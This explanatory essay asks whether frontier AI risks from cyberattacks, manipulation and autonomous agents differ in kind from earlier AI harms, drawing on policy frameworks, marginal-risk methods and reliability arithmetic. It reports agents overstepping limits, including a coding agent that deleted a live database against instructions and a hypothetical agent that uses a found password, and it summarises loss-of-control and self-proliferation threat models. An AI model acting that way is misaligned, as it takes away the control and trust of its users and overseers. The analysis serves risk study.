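# Whether cyber, manipulation and agent risks from frontier AI are new in kind

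## Frontier AI, autonomy and the harms already known

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as drafting a letter, translating it and writing a computer program, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. Most frontier models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and pick up a wide range of skills in the process. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have treated the most capable models as a distinct source of risk. Three frequent examples are cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and AI agents that act on their own. Some writers call these risks new in kind, meaning that they differ in nature from the harm AI was already doing.

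### The basic terms

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore leave the category as more advanced ones appear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and includes agents and robots built on such models.

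The 2023 policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* instead reserved the term for highly capable models that, on good evidence, could "possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". This definition is useful to a regulator who needs to know which models to watch, but it is a poor fit for this question because it makes severe risk part of what "frontier" means. The definition by capability leaves open whether frontier models pose such risks.

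Capability is what a system can do when it, or the person using it, tries. It depends on more than the model. The UK government noted in 2023 that better prompts, tools and surrounding software could raise a model's capability at low cost, and that users often found abilities that tests before release had missed. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is highly autonomous but has very little capability, while a chatbot that solves a hard mathematics problem and then waits for the next question is very capable but has little autonomy.

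An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Engineers usually build one by wrapping a model in a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model for a plan, carries out each step with the right tool, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step.

An employee checking a small company's website for security flaws might paste the code of the login page into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. The chatbot might answer that the page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database, so an attacker could type a command where a name should go, and it might suggest a fix. Then it stops, and the employee decides whether to believe it, whether to test the flaw and whether to change the code.

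An agent gets the site's address and an instruction to find flaws. It lists the pages, types test commands into the forms, reads the error messages and changes its approach when an attempt fails. If it gets in, it checks what an intruder could reach. The employee may approve each step, or approve none and read the results the next morning. The agent could run on the same model that answered in the chat window, but its mistakes can affect a working system before anyone has noticed them.

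The rest of the vocabulary fits the same example:

- Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful end. The employee points the agent at a competitor's site.
- Misalignment is a system's pursuing ends or using means that its developer and user did not intend. The agent comes across a password for the payment supplier's network and uses it, because more access means more flaws to find.
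- Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains by using an AI system. Here it is how much further an intruder gets with the agent than with a search engine and free scanning software.
- A capability evaluation is a test, usually before release, of whether a model can do something dangerous. A developer might build a dummy site with twenty planted flaws and count how many the agent manages to exploit.

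As of December 2026, the leading models match or beat human reference scores on some tests of expert knowledge and computer use. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in teams that divide up a job. According to the World Internet Conference, these systems are still less reliable on messy real-world work.

### Harms already on record

Researchers, journalists and regulators had documented a long list of AI harms well before "frontier risk" became a policy category in 2023. Many came from systems far less capable than today's. People in the field often call these harms "near-term", though "present" would be more accurate.

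Discrimination is probably the most studied of the known harms. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that a program US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The program used predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. General-purpose models have a similar problem because they learn from text full of stereotypes. The UK government observed that deleting race and gender from training data has mostly failed to prevent discrimination, because models infer both from names, locations and other details.

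Clearview AI is the standard case of privacy loss. The *New York Times* reported in January 2020 that the company had gathered more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites, without asking the people in them, and sold police forces a tool that identified people by their faces.

AI errors can cause harm that no one intended. Medical algorithms had misdiagnosed patients in the United States and recommended wrong prescriptions before the UK government wrote its paper. In July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

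False information can come from a model's mistakes or from a person who intends to deceive. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days online in 2022 because it tended to produce inaccurate statements. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, someone circulated a fabricated video in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to have pulled out of the race.

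In fraud, AI has made criminals more convincing when they pretend to be somebody else. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, win a target's trust and then go after accounts, sensitive information or money. Criminals were already imitating the voices of trusted contacts in 2023.

These harms undoubtedly happen, but it is much less clear how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but notes that systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise in reported AI incidents but notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time. The rise in reports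 could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more people paying attention.

Two of these cases also belong to the frontier category, which has always overlapped with the older one. The cloned voice is a tool of manipulation, and the coding agent acted against its user's instructions.

### How the three areas came together

The grouping predates the 2023 summit. In May of that year, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test. The team included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their list included cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, long-horizon planning, and "self-proliferation", by which they meant breaking out of a local environment, earning money and running further AI systems. Long-horizon planning and self-proliferation matter mainly for agents.

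The risks in the table were linked by the size of the harm they could cause. As a guide to "extreme" risk, Shevlane and colleagues suggested damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They considered only harm through misuse or misalignment. They excluded harm from models performing important tasks badly, reasoning that existing tests already suited it, and risks that depend mostly on wider social and economic forces, where testing a model reveals less. The distinction between frontier risks and other risks therefore began partly as a decision about what a new set of tests could usefully measure. That is a reasonable way to scope a research programme, but it does not establish whether the included risks differ in nature from the excluded ones.

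The UK government then sorted the field into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It listed cyberattacks and disinformation under misuse, but it also listed cyber offence under loss of control, alongside manipulation and "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a system to persist, copy itself and adapt across computer networks. The reasoning was that AI existed almost entirely on computers, so a system that reduced human control would most likely do so by manipulating people or breaking into software. The paper described early signs of both capabilities, but stated that no AI system of the time could replicate autonomously. It also called the likelihood of losing control controversial, with many experts thinking it very low.

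The same paper was cautious about calling these risks new. It expected frontier AI to worsen existing cyber risks, mostly by making attacks faster, larger and easier for less skilled people to carry out. It also identified some new attack techniques, such as malware that behaves harmlessly until it recognises its intended victim. It wrote that many of the harms from damage to public information "would not be novel to AI". Citing the summit as the moment when governments declared these risks new in kind therefore reads too much into it.

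The UK government published the summit's closing statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, from intentional misuse or from problems of control. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and described disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify.

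*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller causal account. The paper, by 25 researchers, first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It links the danger to capability and autonomy growing together. It argues, roughly, that companies are building systems that pursue goals and act in the world, but that training does not reliably give a system the goal its developer intended, because the reward signal captures the intention imperfectly and the training data never cover every situation. People's trust, money and access to computers may then all help a capable system pursue the wrong goal, and hacking and social manipulation are ways to get them.

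On this account, cyberattacks and manipulation belong with agents because they are means that agents use. Bengio and colleagues expected existing risks to grow and new ones to appear, including "unprecedented control challenges". This was a forecast made in 2024 about future systems, and they said that nobody knew for certain how AI would develop. They also warned that the tests then in use could sometimes show a dangerous capability but could not reliably rule one out, since a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one.

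By February 2026 the vocabulary had entered corporate reporting. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the company's work on responsible AI, describes a particular focus on "agentic and frontier risks". It refers to "nascent risks posed by frontier AI models" and, in a passage on testing, to the potential for "novel risks" from novel systems. An earlier Google responsibility report had already used "novel risks" for future dangers such as cyber threats. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the post that introduced the new edition, wrote only of "emerging risks".

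Google's list of severe risks covers cyberattacks, CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and harmful manipulation, but not agents. Google discusses agents elsewhere, mostly as a matter of product security. For instance, an agent in the Chrome browser must get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment or posts on social media, and a separate model can veto actions that do not match what the user wanted.

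The stronger wording comes from a trade magazine. In its May 2026 issue, AI Magazine (2026) summarised the frontier risks in Google's report as cyber threats, harmful manipulation and the challenges of autonomous agents. That summary drops the CBRN risks and moves agents into the group. The magazine then explained that these problems arise from increased capability and autonomy, "meaning they are qualitatively different to existing issues", a phrase that is the magazine's own, not Google's.

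Still, the magazine's line sums up what a lot of people seem to believe. Its weak point is the word "meaning", because more capability and autonomy are increases in amount, which sometimes produce something new in kind and sometimes produce more of the same. One could use at least five tests to tell which has happened. The claim to examine is that greater capability and autonomy in frontier AI make cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the actions of agents different in kind from the harms AI was already causing.

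## What would make a risk different in kind

Few of the people who make this claim set it out step by step. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. A risk is new in kind if it passes a stated test. Greater size alone is not enough.
2. Gains in capability and autonomy can carry a risk past such a test.
3. Cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the actions of agents have each passed one, or soon will.
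4. Methods built on observed harm cannot manage risks like these.

The conclusion is that these risks need a category and methods of their own.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, a risk could be quite new and still be manageable with old methods, which would make premise 4 false without affecting the others. Premise 3 contains two claims of very different strength, because evidence about past events can settle "have passed" but only a forecast can support "soon will". The next sections discuss premises 2, 3 and 4 in order.

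In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier of Texas Law argues that regulators should concentrate on "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let malicious actors do harm that was "previously impossible or impractical", and leave intensified versions of old problems mostly to existing law. Frazier treats deepfakes as an old problem because they continue earlier kinds of misinformation, but counts cyberattacks that run without human direction as crossing the threshold. The word "impractical" weakens this distinction, because a harm can become practical simply by getting cheaper, which is a difference of degree rather than kind.

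Other writers assert that the risks are new without saying what makes them new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier AI amplifies existing risks and introduces "qualitatively novel challenges". The paper covers the procedures organisations use to manage risk, and notes that most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose models. That lends some support to premise 4 but has little bearing on premise 3, because a standard can be out of date even when the harms it covers are old.

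### Five tests

The tests below each compare a risk with the way things stood before.

| Test | A risk passes when | What does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Nobody could bring about this harm before, whatever their money or skill | The harm was possible but expensive |
| Actor | A sort of person or group that could not cause the harm now can | The same people cause it more often |
| Choice | A system selects the harmful act as a step towards a goal, and no person chose or approved that act | A machine breaks down, or carries out a harmful step that a person wrote into it |
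| Defence | Existing defences, taken together, no longer hold the harm down, and more of them would not help | The defenders are busier |
| Repair | People can no longer undo a harm that they could once undo | The harm was always permanent |

The outcome and actor tests are easy to run together, and colour printers show the difference. Forged banknotes had existed for centuries, but making a passable one took an engraver's skill and a press. Once homes had good scanners and colour printers, a teenager could do it in a bedroom. The outcome was old and the forger was new, so counterfeiting passed the actor test only. (If nobody at all could cause a harm before, whoever causes it now is trivially a new actor, so the actor test is worth applying only to harms that somebody could already cause.)

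The choice test needs the words "as a step towards a goal" because otherwise a burst pipe, which nobody chooses, would pass. The website-testing agent that used the payment supplier's password passes because the system, not the employee, selected the break-in. A computer worm fails, however far it spreads by itself, because its author wrote the harmful step into it. Passing the test does not clear anyone of blame. The employee, who approved nothing and read the results the next morning, may well be responsible for the break-in despite never having chosen it.

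The defence test is the hardest to apply, because a defence under strain looks a lot like one that has failed. If twice as many attacks call for twice as many guards, and the guards are affordable, the change is one of degree. But if the guards recognise staff by their uniforms and every intruder now wears the right uniform, hiring more guards will not help, and the change is one of kind.

A risk passes the repair test if it makes a harm irreparable that could once be repaired. A bank can replace a stolen password in a minute, but nobody can give a customer new fingerprints, so login theft became partly irreparable when companies started to accept fingerprints in place of passwords. A murder committed with a new weapon does not pass, because death was always permanent.

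A risk that passes any one of the tests is new in kind, which is a low bar. Prank calls pass the outcome test because the telephone made them possible, but they are a minor problem. A risk can therefore be new without being important. Premise 1 rightly keeps size out of the tests, but people must consider it when deciding which risks to worry about.

### OpenAI's criteria and its two thresholds

OpenAI has published criteria of its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI closely tracks a capability under it only if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

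- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
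- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI's list is meant to help the company decide which risks to focus on, so most of its criteria don't address whether a risk is new in kind. Plausibility and measurability concern whether OpenAI can work with a risk, and severity concerns how large the harm would be. "Net new" comes closest to the outcome and actor tests, but it is looser than both. An attack that criminals could already carry out for a million dollars would count as net new just because it now costs a thousand. "Irremediable" resembles the repair test but doesn't include a comparison with the past, and "instantaneous" describes only speed, so an ordinary bomb would meet that criterion.

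OpenAI's criteria do not cover who chooses the harmful act or whether defences hold, but both concerns appear elsewhere in the document. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously, and it worries that better cyber capabilities may upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

The two lists also differ in their logic. A risk must meet all of OpenAI's criteria, whereas one of the five tests is enough for novelty. This matters most for measurability. OpenAI places autonomous replication and adaptation among its "research categories", on the ground that its account of how the harm would come about is not yet mature enough. As with the list that Shevlane and colleagues drew up in 2023, leaving a risk out reflects what tests can handle, and the least familiar risks are likely to be the hardest to measure. (The same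 revision removed persuasion from the framework.)

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases existing threats, and the company requires safeguards before releasing a model that has one. A "Critical" capability carries a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the revised framework, says High capabilities could "amplify existing pathways" and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented pathways.

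So OpenAI does separate amount from kind, but it draws the line in a different place from the five tests. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. This risk passes the actor test, because a novice who can do what used to take a specialist is a new sort of actor. OpenAI still classes it as an existing threat because the weapon is known, and reserves Critical for a dangerous new agent or for a model that completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. On AI research, OpenAI is looser than the tests, because a model can reach Critical through speed, by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months.

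The Critical label went unused until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied it to the cybersecurity abilities of a new model. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. A Critical designation shows that a model has met OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't establish that the risk is different in kind. For AI research, the definition may not identify such a difference.

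OpenAI gives a short version of premise 4 in a footnote to the framework. It writes that experience with past releases is an important source of information about existing risks, but that net-new risks of severe harm may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

### New compared with what?

All five tests depend on a "before", and people choose different ones. The usual term for the comparison is marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible:

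marginal risk = risk with the system − risk at the baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest method for estimating how much risk a model adds. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, but the method applies more widely. An analyst first describes who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of that harm exists without open models and what already defends against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that the models add risk, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

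Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show added risk. A common gap was the baseline. For instance, an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the public internet. An MIT study made no comparison with web search or closed models, and Stanford HAI calls it "a cautionary tale".

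The paper also works through two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers had long used automated tools, the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same technology. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible years before, but users could now adapt an open model to a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a laptop or a phone. The cyber finding dates from February 2024 and now looks outdated. Still, when this method was new, the clearer case of added risk was a harm already being done to identifiable people.

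Marginal risk measures how much risk is added, so it cannot by itself show a difference in kind. But it supplies much of what the tests need. The existing level of harm bears on the outcome and actor tests, and the two steps on defences bear on the defence test. Marginal risk offers very little for the choice test. Kapoor and colleagues considered only intentional misuse, set aside AI takeover scenarios, and warned that their method does not cover risks of which there is no prior understanding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly starts from the risk without language models, using historical rates and case studies, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

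The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's marginal risk, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack succeeds 1 time in 100 with the tools of 2021, 2 times in 100 with today's search engines and free software, 19 times in 100 with a rival company's model and 20 times in 100 with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is then 19 percentage points against the 2021 tools, 18 against today's search engines and free software, and 1 against the rival model.

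Companies use more than one of these baselines, sometimes in the same document. OpenAI uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline when deciding which risks are net new, and its researchers' productivity in 2024 when assessing AI research. Another clause lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections, as long as OpenAI finds that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, at least six developers indicated in their policies that they consider risk relative to competitors' models.

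A company may fairly ask whether its own caution makes the world any safer once a less careful competitor has released something similar, and the rival baseline answers that question. Williams and colleagues grant that this has intuitive appeal, but they add that companies can rarely verify a competitor's abilities and safeguards, that some harms grow with the number of users, and that small increases can pile up unnoticed. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the end point, where every new model looks safe next to the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar warning, especially about open models,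 because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that historical standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap a developer's work.

The fair baseline for judging whether a risk is new in kind is the world of about 2021, including everything that states and criminal groups could do then and the AI systems already in use. Leaving out those systems would make frontier AI look newer than it is. A rival's model is the wrong baseline because only the first model to bring a new danger would look new. Today's internet is not much better, since it is already full of AI tools.

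### The same dispute about computers

Philosophers began having much the same argument about computers in the 1980s. In "What Is Computer Ethics?" (1985), which Brey (2000) calls a classic, James Moor argued that computer ethics should formulate policies for the use of computers. He reasoned that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can program them to do almost anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations. Computers therefore keep making new actions possible before anyone has rules for them, which Moor called a policy vacuum.

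In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Walter Maner argued that computing transforms some moral issues so thoroughly and permanently that they need independent study. Ownership is an old topic, but software made people ask what exactly they own. In Maner's view, cheap and fast encryption had transformed the debate about privacy in the same way. Maner also made the stronger claim that computers had created moral issues that could not have existed without them.

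In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Deborah Johnson asked whether the ethical issues raised by computers were new or were old ones in a new guise. Johnson's answer was a compromise, that computers produce new species of familiar moral problems. Copying a program without permission, for example, is a new kind of property problem. But Donald Gotterbarn, according to teaching notes from the University of Cape Town, denied that the issues were new or unique.

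Herman Tavani argued that a technology can be unique without raising any unique moral issues, and that it is a fallacy to infer unique issues from a unique technology, according to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic. People often make the same inference about frontier AI. AI agents are a new kind of software, but it does not follow that the harm they do is a new kind of harm. An agent that empties a bank account does the same kind of harm as a human thief who empties one. To show that the risk is new in kind, one has to show a relevant difference in outcomes, actors, choices, defences or repair.

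Moor's position suggests that a policy vacuum is a good reason to write new policy whether or not the underlying problem is unique. By the same reasoning, AI-assisted cyberattacks might deserve their own methods even if every one of them were an old crime done faster. The conclusion of the argument about frontier AI could then be true even if premise 3 were false.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a criminal gang that used to send a hundred carefully researched phishing messages a week, each meant to trick someone into giving up a password or money, now sends a million. The outcome is not new, the same gang is responsible, and a person still chooses to send the messages. Victims are also as likely as before to get their money back. Some defences have weakened, because readers who relied on spotting bad grammar have permanently lost that protection. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that filters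 catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, and banks can still query odd payments. As long as those defences hold, mass-produced phishing is not a new kind of risk. It would still meet the "scale" and "cost" parts of OpenAI's "net new" criterion, so that criterion cannot be used to test whether a risk is new in kind.

Location tracking also consists only of repetition, but it creates a risk that is different in kind, because the sightings together reveal things that no single sighting does. A neighbour who sees someone on the high street on Tuesday learns almost nothing, whereas a record of that person's position every few minutes for four months shows where they sleep, which clinic they visit, whether they go to a mosque and whom they are seeing.

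American courts have already had to decide whether this is a difference in kind. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police had not carried out a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car on one journey. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, partly because such records let police retrace the movements of people whom nobody had suspected at the time. No team of detectives could do that, so the practice passes the outcome test. It probably passes the defence test as well, because the expense of following people had protected most of them.

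The tracking in *Carpenter* needed only phone masts and cheap storage, not frontier AI. Frazier, whose main interest is in bioweapons and cyberattacks, takes a similar view of privacy in The Regulatory Review. He argues that systems which combine shopping, transport and social media records can infer facts that a person chose not to give to any one company, and that laws built on consent to collection cannot deal with this. He also concedes that reasonable people might call it an intensified old problem. If this privacy harm is instead new in kind, the line between old and new risks does not match the line between near-term harms and frontier risks, because people usually call privacy harms near-term.

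Suppose a burglar could try every front door in a city in one night. If the city has 200,000 doors and 1 in 100 is unlocked, an ordinary burglar who tries 20 doors a night finds an open one about every fifth night, while this burglar finds all 2,000 the same night. A household that locked its door is as safe as before, but for one that forgot, the chance of a visit that night rises from 1 in 10,000 to a certainty.

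It would have taken 10,000 ordinary burglars to do the same, which a government could perhaps assemble but a criminal never could, so the case passes the actor test. Whether it passes the defence test depends on how long the remedy takes. If people can lock their doors, the city has one terrible night and then existing defences work again. If the locks themselves are faulty and locksmiths need three years to replace them, the defences have effectively failed. The case also somewhat weakens premise 4, because the burglar is new in kind but the best response is still to lock the door.

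### Where to draw a line on a continuum

A critic can object that "different in kind" just means "a lot more", because each of these cases lies on a smooth scale. One more message, sighting or door never makes the difference, so wherever anyone draws the line, somebody can ask why it isn't one step earlier.

Part of the reply is that a distinction can have clear cases even when its boundary is blurred. Noon is clearly day, although no particular minute turns day into night. Physics also has an example of a smooth scale with different things at its two ends. In "More Is Different", a 1972 article in *Science*, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws that govern the parts of a system does not let anyone reconstruct how large collections of those parts will behave. One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at one corner and three hydrogen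 atoms at the others, which turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this about ten times more slowly, and in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, the flip is too rare to observe. The same laws hold throughout, and the flipping does not stop at any particular weight, yet phosphorus trifluoride has a fixed shape for practical purposes, unlike ammonia.

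Anderson's example shows that a difference in amount can become a difference in kind, but not that this has happened with AI. Quoting the article's title as evidence that it has would be a mistake.

The tests avoid part of the objection because they concern the consequences of increasing capability, not a line on the capability scale. Water behind a dam rises gradually, but the height at which it overflows is not arbitrary. Refusing to recognise any line is also a problem, since anyone who accepts every step because it is small will end up accepting any total. *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

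The objection does have force against the choice test. An employee who reads and approves each of an agent's actions has chosen them. One who approves a batch of 200 with a single click, after reading three, has chosen them only in a weak sense, and no fact about the world determines the number at which approval stops being choice. Some thresholds in company policies are also conventional. OpenAI had to decide how much faster AI research must go to count as Critical, and it chose five times. Like a town's speed limit of thirty miles an hour, such a threshold can be reasonable even though the danger doesn't change in kind when it is crossed.

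## How gradual gains in ability can produce sudden changes in what is possible

Premise 2 is that gains in capability and autonomy can make a risk pass one of the five tests. People who defend it often say that AI "jumps". They may mean that ability improves suddenly, with models going from incompetent to competent with little in between. They may mean that the effects change suddenly although ability grew smoothly. Or they may mean that nobody can predict a jump. Each claim can be true without the others. Premise 2 depends only on the claim about effects, but most of the research has been about the other two.

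### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models, which treats the first and third claims as one. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, or weights, where the score rose sharply. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and cited Anderson's "More Is Different".

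*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, a model at 80% per digit scores 33%, and a model at 95% scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for coming close.

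Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their paper. They accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress but doubted that it fully explained the sudden gains.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by their size. On several tests, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. Some of these thresholds remained even when the scoring gave partial credit, so scoring probably does not explain every sudden gain.

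Attempts to predict abilities have also had mixed results. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that training small models specifically on a task made the ability appear earlier, which let them predict some jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But Schaeffer and others reported the same year that multiple-choice scores remain hard to forecast, because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to each wrong answer.

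Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring turns smooth progress into a jump. This matters less for premise 2 than it seems to, because a lot of real harm is all-or-nothing too. Partial credit is a good way to study how a model learns, but an attacker who gets seven of a password's eight characters right still can't log in. Some harms do come in degrees, and persuasion may be one of them, since a message that sways slightly more people usually has slightly more effect.

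### A task of fifty steps

Suppose an agent has to get fifty steps right to break into a company's network and copy its files, and one uncorrected failure ruins the attempt. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attempt succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | All fifty steps succeed | The same, if the agent can notice and redo a failed step once |
|---|---|---|
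| 90% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The agent improves only gradually between the first row and the second, with reliability rising by nine percentage points, but a task that almost always failed now succeeds more often than not.

The last column shows why error correction matters. One retry cuts a 10% failure rate to 1%, so an agent that can repair its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. These figures are generous because they assume that the agent notices every failure, that the failure does no damage (such as setting off an alarm), and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps on the first try but notices only half its failures completes the task about 6% of the time.

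Assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently makes the jump look sharper than it usually is. An agent that misunderstands the network at step three will probably go on making mistakes. At the extreme, an agent that gets every step right on nine targets and every step wrong on the tenth also averages 90% per step, but it finishes nine attempts in ten. The change becomes more gradual as mistakes cluster in the same attempts.

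When an attacker can make many attempts, the jump still happens, but at a lower level of ability. An attacker who runs the 90% agent against a thousand similar companies can expect about five successes. With an 80% agent, the chance of even one success across all thousand is 1.4%. For this attacker, the important change comes somewhere between 80% and 90%, well before a company testing the agent on its own network would notice much difference.

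Profitability can also create a threshold. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, each attempt costs $10, and a success brings in $1,000. The attacker breaks even if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, which requires a success rate of about 91% per step. At 90% the attacker loses about half the money spent, and at 92% makes a profit of about the same size. A gain of two percentage points is therefore enough to make the attack profitable, which attracts more attackers.

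Autonomy can arrive suddenly for the same reason. If a person checks the 90% agent's work after every ten steps and has it redo failed blocks, the agent will finish, but it will need about fourteen blocks where a perfect agent would need five. Without those checks, the same agent almost never finishes. Supervised work therefore improves gradually, while unsupervised work on long jobs goes from impractical to practical over a fairly narrow range of reliability.

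Skilled intruders could already carry out all fifty steps, so the outcome is not new. However, an agent could let people complete the intrusion who could not have managed those steps themselves.

### A repair backlog

The second example concerns the defence test, and it also requires no sudden jump in anyone's skill. Suppose the defenders of some widely used software can fix 120 flaws a month. If researchers and attackers together find 100 a month, the defenders keep up. If AI tools raise that to 150, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. If the defenders fixed flaws in the order they were found, a new one would then wait three months, and the wait would keep getting longer.

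Discoveries rose by half, from 100 to 150 a month, but the backlog went from stable to endlessly growing. The rise from 100 to 120 used up the spare repair capacity, and everything above that added to the backlog. Real queues give some warning because flaws arrive in bunches, so the backlog lengthens before discoveries reach 120. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and repair times both vary at random, an average of 5 flaws are open at 100 discoveries a month, 19 at 114 and 119 at 119.

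If AI also speeds up repair, the result depends on which side gains more. A rise in repairs from 120 to 150 a month stops the backlog from growing but leaves the 360 flaws in place. At 180 a month, the defenders need another year to clear them. If repairs and discoveries both rise by half at the same time, the backlog never forms. But somebody has to test each fix, and then thousands of customers have to install it, so a tool that writes fixes ten times faster may raise the number of completed repairs by much less than tenfold.

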